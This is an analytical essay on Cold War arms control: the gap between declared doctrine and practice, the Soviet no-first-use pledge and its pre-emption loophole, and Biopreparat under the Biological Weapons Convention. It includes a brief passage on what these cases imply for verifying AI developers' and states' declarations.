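# Gaps between declared doctrine and actual practice in Cold War arms control, and what they imply for trust in AI declarations

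## What counts as a gap between declared doctrine and practice?

Arms control is cooperation between military rivals to limit their weapons or how they might use them. The usual formulation comes from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that enemies still share an interest in avoiding an unwanted war, limiting the cost of preparing for war, and reducing the damage if it comes. Michael Krepon quotes the passage in *Defining Arms Control* (2009), on the blog Arms Control Wonk. The best-known Cold War example is SALT I, the first product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which consists of two agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement capped the number of missile launchers on each side.

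Arms control agreements depend on what governments say about themselves, and so do many promises that never become treaties. Archives, defectors and official admissions have since shown that some Cold War declarations were false. Others had loopholes, and still others were true but the other side did not believe them.

### Words, plans and ways of checking

Declaratory policy is what a state says in public about when and how it would use its weapons. Employment policy consists of the plans, targets and orders that would govern their use. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, made declaratory policy in early 1954 when he announced that the United States would rely on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", by which he plainly meant nuclear attack. From the early 1960s, American employment policy was mainly set out in the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the secret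 plan for nuclear war.

American officials knew that declared doctrine and practice could differ. In the early 1970s an inter-agency group reviewed nuclear policy for the Nixon administration. The group listed "declared versus actual employment policy" among the inconsistencies it found in its *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The public believed that American missiles threatened Soviet cities and factories, and administration statements named no targets, but the actual plan focused mostly on military forces. Olav Njolstad (1994) concludes in *In Search of Superiority*, a history of American nuclear policy, that nobody should analyse declarations in isolation, because their power to deter depended on how Moscow judged American will and capability.

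Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. American and Soviet inspectors later did some of this in person, for instance under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the 1972 agreements had no inspectors. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into checking compliance without entering the other side's territory. The two governments agreed to rely on national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite, radar and seismic sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

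A confidence-building measure is a more modest step, meant to reduce suspicion without limiting any weapon. In the *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975, the members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops and to invite foreign observers on a voluntary basis.

### Four kinds of promise

How much a rival can see depends on what the promise is about. A promise about future use, such as the 1982 Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, is the hardest to check because a breach cannot be proved until the weapons are used. Analysts could watch missiles, exercises and alert levels, and read military journals, but most weapons that can retaliate can also strike first.

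A promise to give up an activity concerns the present, so in principle there is evidence to find if a state breaks it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its central ban, in Article I, depends on purpose. In the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), states may not hold biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful ends. Such equipment as fermenters is called dual-use because it can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. A satellite photograph of the building would not show which purpose the equipment served, and the convention has no inspection system to send anyone inside.

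Promises about a site's purpose have the same problem, though negotiators sometimes found a way around it. A large radar that gives warning of a missile attack might also guide interceptors in a nationwide defence, which the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) forbade. Article VI therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because location and direction can both be checked in a photograph. But according to a Department of State analysis of the treaty, the parties also agreed to exempt large radars that tracked objects in space. A government could put a radar deep inland and say it was for watching satellites, and the dispute would again be about the radar's purpose.

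Declared numbers are the easiest claims to check, at least for large objects that stay put. On 18 June 1979, the Soviet delegation signed a statement of its own forces, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted. It listed 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 launchers for missiles on submarines, and 156 heavy bombers. American analysts could count silos and submarine tubes from above, but not spare missiles in a shed, which is one reason the talks dealt in launchers. They also could not see how many warheads a missile carried. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that the statement accompanied, therefore counted every missile of a type that had flown with several warheads as if it carried several. Tanks are harder to count than silos because a crew can drive one under a roof or out of the area a treaty covers.

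### Four kinds of gap

Suppose that a rival does find practice that fails to match the declaration. It still has to work out how the mismatch arose.

The declaration may have been false when officials made it. The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1975 while running a secret biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. It is harder to establish how common such lies are. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom set out to break a treaty, and that ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the slow pace of change explain more of the apparent breaches. They based this judgement on general familiarity with foreign affairs, and held that nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance. They also wrote that every Soviet arms control violation on Washington's annual list was open to dispute,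 except a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. That claim is hard to reconcile with the biological programme, which Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the year before. Undetected lies are missing from any list of violations, so the low count deserves some suspicion.

A declaration can also be true and leave a loophole. Under the Helsinki threshold, a state could exercise 24,000 troops and tell nobody. During SALT I, the American delegation wanted a definition of a "heavy" missile. The Soviet side would not accept one, so the Americans announced their own, and the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was bigger than the American definition allowed. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979, Ambassador Robert Buchheim, who dealt with compliance questions in the joint US-Soviet commission, said that such one-sided statements did not bind the other party. Sidney Graybeal, another arms control official,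 added that silence does not mean agreement. The gap was between the treaty and what Americans had told one another it meant, and no Soviet official had broken a promise. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that one-sided statements are tempting when a government wants to reassure its own public.

In other cases leaders mean what they say, but the organisation does not carry it out. Nixon said several times that he wanted a range of nuclear options so that he could match his response to the provocation. The NSSM 169 working group found that nobody at the national level had taken any step to put this into effect. The SIOP still offered five attack options, the smallest of which used 2,500 warheads. The military planners were only partly at fault, because they had the means to draw up smaller attacks but had received no policy on what these were for. Sometimes the organisation lacks money or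 skill. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Soviet successor states, many of which may have lacked the expertise to destroy the weapons that Moscow had promised to destroy.

Finally, a government may keep a commitment for years and then abandon it. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty and left in June 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). The withdrawal was lawful, and the treaty's six-month notice period gave Russia time to react. When Russia abandoned the Soviet no-first-use pledge in 1993, its rivals had no right to warning, because a unilateral pledge has no withdrawal clause.

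Deliberate violations and permitted conduct can look alike to an outside observer. In the 1970s American crews put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, although the United States had promised not to impede Soviet monitoring by deliberate concealment. A Soviet analyst might have seen this as cheating, but an American lawyer could point to the next sentence of the agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), under which neither side had to change its current construction practices. The crews may have wanted only to keep the weather out. Chayes and Chayes regard the episode as the kind of probe of the treaty's limits that both sides more or less expected, and SALT II settled the matter by banning shelters that impeded monitoring. Observers can also make mistakes because their intelligence is imperfect. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in the journal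 *World Politics*, treats this as a source of uncertainty separate from deliberate misrepresentation and from problems of interpretation and control.

### Plan, capability and intention

An old war plan that includes a nuclear first strike does not usually prove that the government's peaceful declarations were lies, because armed forces plan for many contingencies, including some that their leaders dread and have not decided how to meet. A plan is what the staff has prepared. It differs from capability, which is what the forces could do, and from intention, which is what the leaders would choose.

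American policy under Truman shows how much the three can differ. In September 1948 the National Security Council approved NSC-30, a top-secret paper on atomic warfare. As Njolstad recounts, it required the armed services to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and to plan accordingly, but it reserved the decision to the president and advised against announcing what he was likely to decide. The resulting plans specified which Soviet targets the bombers were to hit, but not whether Truman would send them. The plans were also a poor guide to capability, because Truman refused to tell the planners how many bombs the country had, and several plans named far more targets than there were bombs.

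A single document can also cover opposite cases. Under the NSSM 169 working group's proposed policy, Soviet intercontinental missiles would be the lowest-priority targets if the United States struck second, but a higher priority if it struck first. Quoting only one case would therefore give misleading evidence of what the United States intended.

Plans are still evidence. In the early 1970s, a president who wanted a small strategic strike had no ready option below 2,500 warheads, whatever he had said in public. The test is the range of actions the forces have prepared for. If the archive also holds a serious plan for absorbing an attack and retaliating, a first-use plan is weak evidence of what the leaders would have done. It is much stronger evidence if the retaliation plan is missing or the forces never trained for it.

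### How far a declaration should move a rival

Realists in international relations tend to dismiss no-first-use pledges as "cheap talk", a phrase that *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* attributes to them. Suppose, for example, that a rival sees a 25 per cent chance that a government is sincere. A sincere government would certainly make the pledge, and an insincere one would make it nine times out of ten because it gives up nothing by doing so. The pledge should then raise the rival's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If the government also passes an inspection that a sincere government always passes and a cheat passes one time in ten, the estimate rises to about 79 per cent, with nearly all of the increase coming from the inspection.

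*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) examines the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges and concludes that adversaries believe such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the state's forces cannot strike first. Both conditions are rare. A 2009 proposal on Arms Control Wonk sought to make a pledge harder to abandon by writing no-first-use into an executive order that would guide military planners. This would tie declaratory policy to employment policy, though the president could still override the order and a rival could not read the planners' secret guidance.

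A state may comply honestly with a treaty without other states being able to tell. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaching the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Pentagon set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to review each proposed test against detailed internal rules. The staff applied the rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the design limits that made a test lawful were not necessarily visible from outside. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same assurance from Moscow.

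Declarations about AI raise this difficulty in several forms. A human-control pledge is a state's promise that people, not AI systems, will make certain military decisions in the future. A developer's safety process, the tests and safeguards it says it applies to its models, takes place inside a company, much as the Pentagon's reviews took place inside a ministry. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that developers share incident reports and publish system cards, which describe a model's risks, but both still rest largely on the developer's own account. Compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, looks more like missile launchers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, judged that states could reduce the problems of verifying large-scale training to a level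 that nuclear verification had managed, provided they first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them.

A government that believes a rival's false reassurance leaves itself exposed, but one that disbelieves a true reassurance may arm against a danger that never existed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes a similar problem with nuclear threats, where people who hear too many false alarms stop preparing and people who dismiss a real threat as a bluff may face catastrophe. What should a government infer from a rival's declaration about a missile, a laboratory or an AI system when it cannot check the claim?

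## Did Soviet war plans contradict the 1982 no-first-use pledge?

On 15 June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read a message from Leonid Brezhnev at the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament. In it the Soviet Union assumed "an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons". The obligation took effect immediately and did not depend on other nuclear powers making the same pledge, though Brezhnev urged them to. He did not specify what would count as being first.

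The pledge suited Soviet military interests. NATO, the Western alliance, openly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first. The usual explanation, given in the encyclopedia article *No first use*, is that the Soviet army had overwhelming conventional superiority. If the defence of West Germany was collapsing, NATO commanders could ask their political leaders for permission to use nuclear weapons against the advancing troops. A mutual ban on first use would have removed this threat without reducing the tank forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Pact had less need to use nuclear weapons first. According to *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), a Top Secret CIA assessment declassified in the 2020s, the Pact believed that it could win a European war without doing so, barring unforeseen events.

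Brezhnev also had an audience in Western Europe, where NATO was preparing to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles despite large protests. CIA analysts counted support for anti-nuclear movements among Moscow's attempts to hamper the deployments. The pledge fits that purpose, though it could still have been sincere. Time's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Doctrine* reports that successive American administrations had said they were prepared to fight a nuclear war, and to start one if necessary to stop Soviet aggression. They meant these statements to deter Moscow, but Time expected the United States to keep losing the public argument.

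NATO repeatedly rejected calls to adopt a no-first-use policy. Talmadge and colleagues judge such pledges by a theory of costly signals. Brezhnev's pledge was a weak signal by that standard, because it removed no missiles from Europe and a successor could take it back in another speech.

### Plans from before the pledge

The best-known Warsaw Pact war plans predate the 1982 pledge, so they cannot show whether the Soviet Union kept it. A Czechoslovak plan of October 1964, found in the Prague military archive, called for the country's army to advance towards Lyon behind a large number of nuclear strikes. A map from a 1979 exercise, which the Polish government released in 2005, shows mushroom clouds over West Germany and the Low Countries.

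Much of the scholarly evidence also predates the 1982 pledge. In announcing a volume of Warsaw Pact documents, the National Security Archive (2005), a research organisation in Washington, reported that the alliance had planned to use nuclear weapons first, "ostensibly to preempt" the West. It lists two documents in support, a Soviet marshal's analysis of a 1977 exercise and a 1978 Soviet statement to the Pact's chiefs of staff. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses treats Soviet exercises as clear evidence that Soviet forces intended to use nuclear weapons first and on a large scale, but its main example, Shchit-76, took place six years before the pledge.

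The East German army left behind some 25,000 files, which researchers began to read after German unification in 1990. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) describes several exercises recorded in them. In "Brotherhood in Arms", in 1980, the East German, Soviet and Polish commanders had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They chose to use them, and the organisers divided 135 nuclear bombs and 185 short-range missiles among the participating forces. The stated aim of Soiuz-81, a year later, was to practise commanding a strategic offensive with nuclear weapons.

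This material still shows what Soviet and allied staffs were used to doing, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether they did anything differently after June 1982. But a lack of change would be hard to interpret. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises a Pentagon-funded interview project, which reported that the Soviet Union had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s. Brezhnev also reportedly renounced pre-emption, or striking first because the enemy seems about to strike, in 1980. If this is right, the pledge only made an existing policy public, and unchanged exercises after 1982 would not count against it. Otherwise, unchanged exercises are what one would expect if nobody had passed the pledge on to the planners.

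### Exercises after the pledge

Boll reports less from the years after the pledge. At the end of exercise Soiuz-83, the Pact's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, said that the war would continue until the complete destruction of the enemy and would force the Pact to use its entire arsenal. He described how the Pact would fight, but his words, which Boll quotes from a 1993 magazine article, leave open who would use nuclear weapons first.

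Nuclear operations then seem to have dropped out of the exercises for a few years, but they returned in 1988. In a 1989 staff exercise, officers simulated the use of 76 nuclear weapons on Schleswig-Holstein, West Germany's northernmost state. The East German forces held two more nuclear exercises in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had opened. That June, when East Germany already had a freely elected government, East German and Soviet forces practised a nuclear attack on NATO troops.

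Boll infers from such war games that Pact troops would have received permission to use nuclear weapons from the beginning of an offensive. This goes further than the evidence. A game in which the Pact fires 76 weapons shows what the staff wanted to practise. Testing the pledge would also require knowing what NATO had done earlier in the scenario, which Boll does not say. He acknowledges that researchers had found no record of how the Soviet leadership would have authorised a strike. He also relies on a January 1992 press conference by the German defence minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, but the three exercises he takes from it date from 1979 to 1981, before the pledge.

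The mid-1980s pause is just as hard to interpret. It might mean that the pledge reached the planners after some delay. But the nuclear exercises resumed a year after the whole Pact had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which is odd if declarations shaped the exercise programme.

The CIA studied a larger sample of more than 100 Pact exercises between 1970 and 1985 that featured nuclear use in Europe. NATO used nuclear weapons first in about 55 per cent of them and the Pact in 25 per cent. Both struck at once in 10 per cent, and the analysts could not tell who went first in the remaining 10 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of the pledge's effect because more than three quarters of the period came before it. The analysts did note that NATO went first even more often in recent exercises. This could mean that the pledge had changed Soviet practice, but it could also reflect propaganda,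 since the CIA thought the scripts served both training and propaganda.

Exercises also began to introduce nuclear weapons later in a simulated war, but this change started too early for the pledge to explain it. In the early 1960s, NATO's exercises turned nuclear after one or a few days of fighting. By the late 1970s they did so after about a week, and the Warsaw Pact's exercises followed a nearly identical trend.

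In several recent exercises described in the assessment, the war opened with a sudden conventional NATO attack by cruise missiles and hundreds of aircraft, many of which could carry nuclear weapons. Pact commanders could have treated this as the moment to pre-empt, but the CIA never detected them doing so.

### How striking first could count as a response

The same analysts nevertheless concluded in June 1986 that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". They judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or to prevent a general defeat. Using nuclear weapons to prevent defeat would have broken the pledge under any interpretation, but Pact theorists paid that possibility little attention because they thought defeat unlikely. It is less clear whether pre-emption would have broken the pledge.

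The first was an assumption that NATO would use nuclear weapons first. Pact analysts had studied NATO's exercises and found that it had done so in every one since the mid-1960s. In a war, they thought NATO might do so when Pact troops threatened to break through along the river Weser, and were virtually certain it would when Pact troops tried to cross the Rhine. The Pact's conventional success would therefore tend to bring on the nuclear war it hoped to avoid.

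Warsaw Pact writers expected NATO to begin with limited strikes near the front, find them ineffective, and escalate to using several hundred warheads. Soviet doctrine held that the side which delivered the first massed strike would gain a decisive advantage, perhaps enough to win the war. Anyone who accepted both claims had a strong reason not to wait for NATO's massed strike. Once intelligence detected that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons on a large scale, Soviet forces would try to destroy its missiles, airfields and command posts first.

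According to the CIA, Soviet doctrine required the Warsaw Pact to initiate nuclear use when it believed NATO had already decided to use nuclear weapons, and the Soviets did not consider this true "first use". A planner who holds that belief can regard NATO as the first user and the Soviet strike as a response, even though the Soviet strike lands first.

If the Soviet Union had struck because it expected a NATO nuclear attack, no NATO government would have accepted that NATO had used nuclear weapons first. Suppose that Warsaw Pact divisions reach the Rhine and NATO moves its warheads out of storage to protect them from attack. The American president has not decided to use them and may never do so. Soviet intelligence notices the movement and concludes that a massed strike is coming, and a few hours later Soviet warheads explode across West Germany.

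How much the loophole allowed depended on what the Soviet side accepted as proof of a coming NATO strike. A missile in flight is strong evidence, although sensors can fail. An intercepted launch order is weaker, and the movement of warheads is weaker still, because armies also disperse weapons to protect them. In the CIA's account, Soviet forces planned to pre-empt if large-scale NATO nuclear use seemed "imminent or unavoidable", and a general could think a strike unavoidable before anyone had started to prepare it.

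CIA analysts believed that the Soviets lacked confidence in their ability to detect NATO's preparations and would have to rely on their expectations about when NATO was likely to strike. The Soviets expected a strike when the fighting reached the Weser and the Rhine. The CIA expected the Soviet threshold for pre-emption to fall significantly at those points, when Soviet nuclear forces would also be at maximum readiness.

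Soviet forces may have prepared to use nuclear weapons first in peacetime. In November 1983, seventeen months after the pledge, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2025), Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or to counterattack. Only pre-emption would have contradicted the pledge, and the board's wording leaves both possibilities open.

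The CIA's assessment is better evidence than a list of war games because the agency's analysts also had access to secret Pact military writings. They were still inferring what leaders would do from what officers wrote and practised in peacetime. They considered whether Soviet political leaders held different views, but thought it unlikely because those leaders were deeply involved in defence planning. That was reasonable in 1986, but a Soviet general later gave reason to doubt it.

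### What the officers said afterwards

General Andrian Danilevich advised the chief of the General Staff on military doctrine and directed a three-volume work on how a future war might go. He was the main source for John Hines, an American analyst who interviewed Soviet officers and officials as the Cold War ended. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on these interviews, reports Danilevich's account of an exercise in 1972. In his telling, Brezhnev heard that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens, and then had to press a button to order retaliation. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

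Danilevich said that from then until 1990 the political leadership took no part in any exercise with nuclear weapons. It also never again inquired seriously into the General Staff's nuclear strategy, so the military developed its scenarios alone. Some plans and exercises included a first strike on the United States, but the politicians never discussed launching one. If this is accurate, the CIA was wrong about how closely Soviet leaders followed nuclear planning. Brezhnev could have made the 1982 pledge in good faith without knowing what his generals would recommend when they saw NATO moving its warheads.

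*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the interview records. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who headed the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, told Hines in February 1991 that nuclear use had to be avoided if at all possible. He added that pre-emption had not been technically possible until very recently, and that any decision would take so long that the Soviet Union could only respond. These are practical objections, not a claim that the General Staff had given up pre-emption on principle, and "until very recently" implies that it had become feasible.

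Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, went further in a December 1992 interview with Hines and colleagues, saying that nobody on the Soviet side was capable of initiating a first strike. He said the Pact would have crushed NATO's conventional forces in Europe, and NATO would have had to use nuclear weapons first. He added that Soviet crews had orders to blow up missiles that were about to be captured rather than fire them. He also described a control system designed to launch Soviet missiles while American missiles were still in the air. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and a launch order took 13 seconds to reach every site. Such a launch is compatible with the pledge because the enemy has already fired, but a launch based on a false alarm would be first use.

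Lieutenant General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, described pre-emption openly. If the General Staff saw no sign that NATO was about to launch, it would attack NATO's launchers and warhead stores with conventional weapons. If it did see preparations, it would want to use nuclear weapons before NATO could. Batenin said Soviet intelligence would detect crews fitting warheads to missiles and loading nuclear bombs and artillery. It also listened to the hourly signal NATO used to test its nuclear release circuits, and expected to recognise a real order.

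Batenin deserves more weight than Korobushin on pre-emption, because a retired general who wanted to clear his service's name would hardly volunteer this account. It also matches the CIA's description of the plan. But Batenin was confident that Soviet intelligence would know when NATO was preparing to launch, while the CIA doubted it. The CIA's doubts seem more plausible, because each side would be attacking the other's reconnaissance during the war, and professional pride may have coloured Batenin's view.

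Batenin's account is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980. Perhaps the renunciation covered only an intercontinental strike on the United States, not the plans for Europe. The interviewers did not think the Soviet leadership had ruled out pre-emption. According to Burr and Savranskaya, they criticised American officials for coming to underrate the possibility, since an American move in a crisis could have provoked a Soviet strike. They also complained that analysts who read the East German files had confused pre-emption with a policy of striking first. The distinction is historically fair, but it would have done little to reassure a NATO commander.

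All of this testimony should be treated with some caution. The officers had served a state that lost the Cold War, and they had reputations to protect. Many were uncomfortable with tape recorders, so several records are based on the interviewer's notes. A former Central Committee official who had helped arrange interviews sat in on Korobushin's and joined the conversation. The witnesses also contradict one another. Akhromeev said the General Staff had not considered war imminent in the early 1980s, whereas Batenin remembered the period as the tensest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Korobushin insisted that an automatic system for launching missiles was in place, but Danilevich said the Soviet Union had halted its development. These disagreements at least suggest that the officers had not agreed on a story beforehand.

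### An East German plan with two versions

Siegfried Lautsch headed the operations department of the East German military district at Neubrandenburg, whose troops would have formed the 5th Army in wartime. In *Kämpfen können, um nicht kämpfen zu müssen*, Lautsch (2021) describes the actual war plans he worked on in 1983 and 1985 and the plan that replaced them in 1988.

The 1983 plan had a defensive and an offensive version, and the army could carry out either from the same positions. In the offensive version, it would break up the Dutch corps facing it and advance across Lower Saxony to beyond the Weser in five to seven days, cutting NATO's supply route through the port of Bremerhaven. The planners thought the army might attack before NATO did, if they had reliable evidence that NATO intended an offensive. Like the nuclear strike in the CIA's assessment, this attack was pre-emptive and depended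 on judging the intentions of an enemy that had not yet moved. Regimental commanders learned only the defensive version. They would hear about the offensive one during mobilisation, for which the Pact expected to have 30 days or more.

In 1985 the staff dropped the offensive version. The troops moved closer to the border, and their task was now to repel an invasion and restore the frontier. Lautsch stresses that this rethinking began before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. He attributes it to the cost of the war in Afghanistan, unrest in Poland, American sanctions and new American concepts for striking deep behind the front. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, had also pressed Soviet generals to defend the country at its border, because in earlier exercises they had let NATO advance 100 to 150 kilometres before counterattacking. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines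 in the 70s and 80s*, concludes from East German files that Pact exercises long envisaged an offensive to reach the Channel within days, and that defensive strategies came in only gradually under Gorbachev, against strong East German opposition. Honecker's objection may help to explain that opposition, since a defence that let NATO advance first would have given up East German territory.

The 1985 plan does not show that the Pact wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons first, although Lautsch argues that it does. The plan covered where troops would stand and how far they would go, and Lautsch himself writes that the Pact would have repelled an aggressor with conventional weapons and, if necessary, with nuclear ones. "If necessary" is a looser condition than the pledge, which allowed nuclear use only after the other side had used nuclear weapons.

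Lautsch's evidence has other limits. He knew the plans of only one East German army, in a group with another East German army and six Soviet ones. Only three East Germans were allowed to know the country's whole plan. Soviet commanders chose the nuclear targets, which troubled him at the time. He reconstructed the maps himself, and he says he wants to correct what he regards as insinuations about the Pact. But he published against the wishes of some former East German generals and criticises the planning he took part in. The staff assumed that every NATO unit was at full strength, for example, and he suspects this was partly to justify the plan.

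When the East German army dissolved, its staff destroyed some of the 5th Army's operational plans and handed others to the Soviet command. Lautsch says none of them reached the East German archives. Boll describes a detailed offensive along five axes, with assigned units and nuclear targets, and insists that these were more than contingency plans. Boll may be right, since the sources include interviews with former East German officers. But if Lautsch is correct about the archives, the surviving files contain far more about exercises than about operational plans, and exercises don't establish what the army would have been ordered to do in a war.

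### The defensive doctrine of 1987

In May 1987 the Pact's leaders met in Berlin and adopted a new military doctrine. They declared that they would under no circumstances begin military action against another state or alliance, and that they would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear promise extended Brezhnev's pledge to the whole alliance, but the promise not to begin military action may have mattered more for nuclear risk. According to the CIA, the danger of pre-emption was greatest when Pact troops were breaking through on the Weser or crossing the Rhine. An army that stopped at its own border would not reach either river, so a defensive plan would have made the loophole less dangerous without closing it.

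Sources disagree on whether the armies put the doctrine into practice. Lautsch cites the 1988 plan as evidence that they did. It had no offensive version and spread three divisions over about 150 kilometres, consistent with the troop cuts Gorbachev announced that December. NATO's commander, General John Galvin, saw less change. Boll recalls him saying in a talk in the summer of 1988 that the only evident difference in Pact tactics was a slight defensive delay before the offensive began. The National Security Archive goes further, saying that a defensive strategy proved impossible to introduce before the system disintegrated.

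These views can be reconciled. A staff can rewrite a plan in a few months, while training and habits change slowly, and a defensive plan may still include nuclear strikes. The 76 weapons simulated in 1989 therefore show that the Pact still expected to fight a nuclear war if it had to, but not that Lautsch's plan was a sham.

Boll considers several explanations for the continued nuclear exercises. The new doctrine may have been a goal for later, and cautious generals may have wanted to keep the nuclear option while NATO's conventional weapons improved. They may also have wanted NATO to see the exercises, expect nuclear weapons to be used from the outset of a war, and be deterred from attacking. In that case the exercises would also have been declarations, meant for a different audience, that conflicted with what the diplomats were saying.

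Batenin's memories support the idea that the politicians and the generals were acting separately. He told Hines and colleagues that by 1987 many in the General Staff thought they finally had everything they needed for deep offensive operations in Europe. They held war games and exercises that spring, while the Pact was preparing to announce its defensive doctrine. In December, Gorbachev signed the treaty that abolished the SS-20, the missile on which the concept of deep operations relied. Batenin also said that Gorbachev owned a copy of Danilevich's three volumes but never read it.

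### The pledge abandoned

Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, in the first military doctrine it adopted after the Soviet collapse. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved two years earlier, and Russia no longer had the stronger conventional army in Europe. In its 2000 doctrine, it reserved the right to answer a large-scale conventional attack with nuclear weapons, which was close to NATO's position during the Cold War. The reversal suggests that the pledge had depended on conventional strength, though it does not prove that Brezhnev lied in 1982. If so, a rival could have judged how long the pledge would last by tracking the balance of conventional forces.

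The evidence that the pledge left a loophole for pre-emption is stronger than the evidence that it was a lie. Showing that it was false when Brezhnev made it would require a Soviet decision or plan, from after June 1982, to use nuclear weapons first even if NATO was not preparing to do so. The East German files, the CIA's findings and the interviews contain no such decision or plan. There is also good evidence that Soviet forces prepared to be struck first, since they trained constantly to rebuild their units after a massive NATO strike and the state spent heavily on systems for retaliation. Given these preparations, a plan for pre-emption is weak evidence that the leaders wanted to go first.

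The loophole was still large, because it covered the situation in which nuclear war in Europe was most likely to start and left the decision to intelligence officers and generals whose nuclear planning the politicians seem to have largely ignored. NATO was therefore right not to rely on the pledge, but would have been wrong to infer from Soviet war plans that the Soviet Union was looking for a chance to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet General Staff's own operational plans could still change this judgement. Lautsch says that they are probably in Moscow and that no outside researcher has ever seen them.

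## How did the Soviet Union run Biopreparat while bound by the Biological Weapons Convention?

The two-volume study of Soviet war planning by Hines and colleagues, which includes the testimony behind it, does not cover biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that the words "biology" and "biological" appear in neither volume. His main explanation is that very few people, even in the General Staff, had access to the biological programme, though some of the witnesses must have known that a leading scientist had defected from it in 1989. The Soviet state kept the programme more secret than its nuclear weapons because a treaty was about to make it illegal.

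Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from its scientists. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg spent about a decade on a history of it, published in 2012, and interviewed about a dozen participants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Slides posted by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, summarise the book and draw on the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official. The scientists could describe their own institutes in detail, but they lacked the clearance to see how the Politburo and the General Staff made decisions, so that part of the story depends on what colleagues told them.

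### A treaty with no inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, and its draft covered research and included some verification. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text and, according to CISSM, removed both provisions. The two superpowers therefore share responsibility for the treaty's main weakness.

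Article I's ban depends on purpose, so it covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But it also lets states argue endlessly about where defensive research ends, according to *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. Article II gave members nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use, but the treaty provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

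The Soviet leadership decided to expand its programme while these talks were under way. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, when the United States was renouncing its own biological weapons. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the government then approved three joint decrees governing the work, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. In a recent interview, the current director of one of the institutes involved still described the subject of these decrees as "biosecurity".

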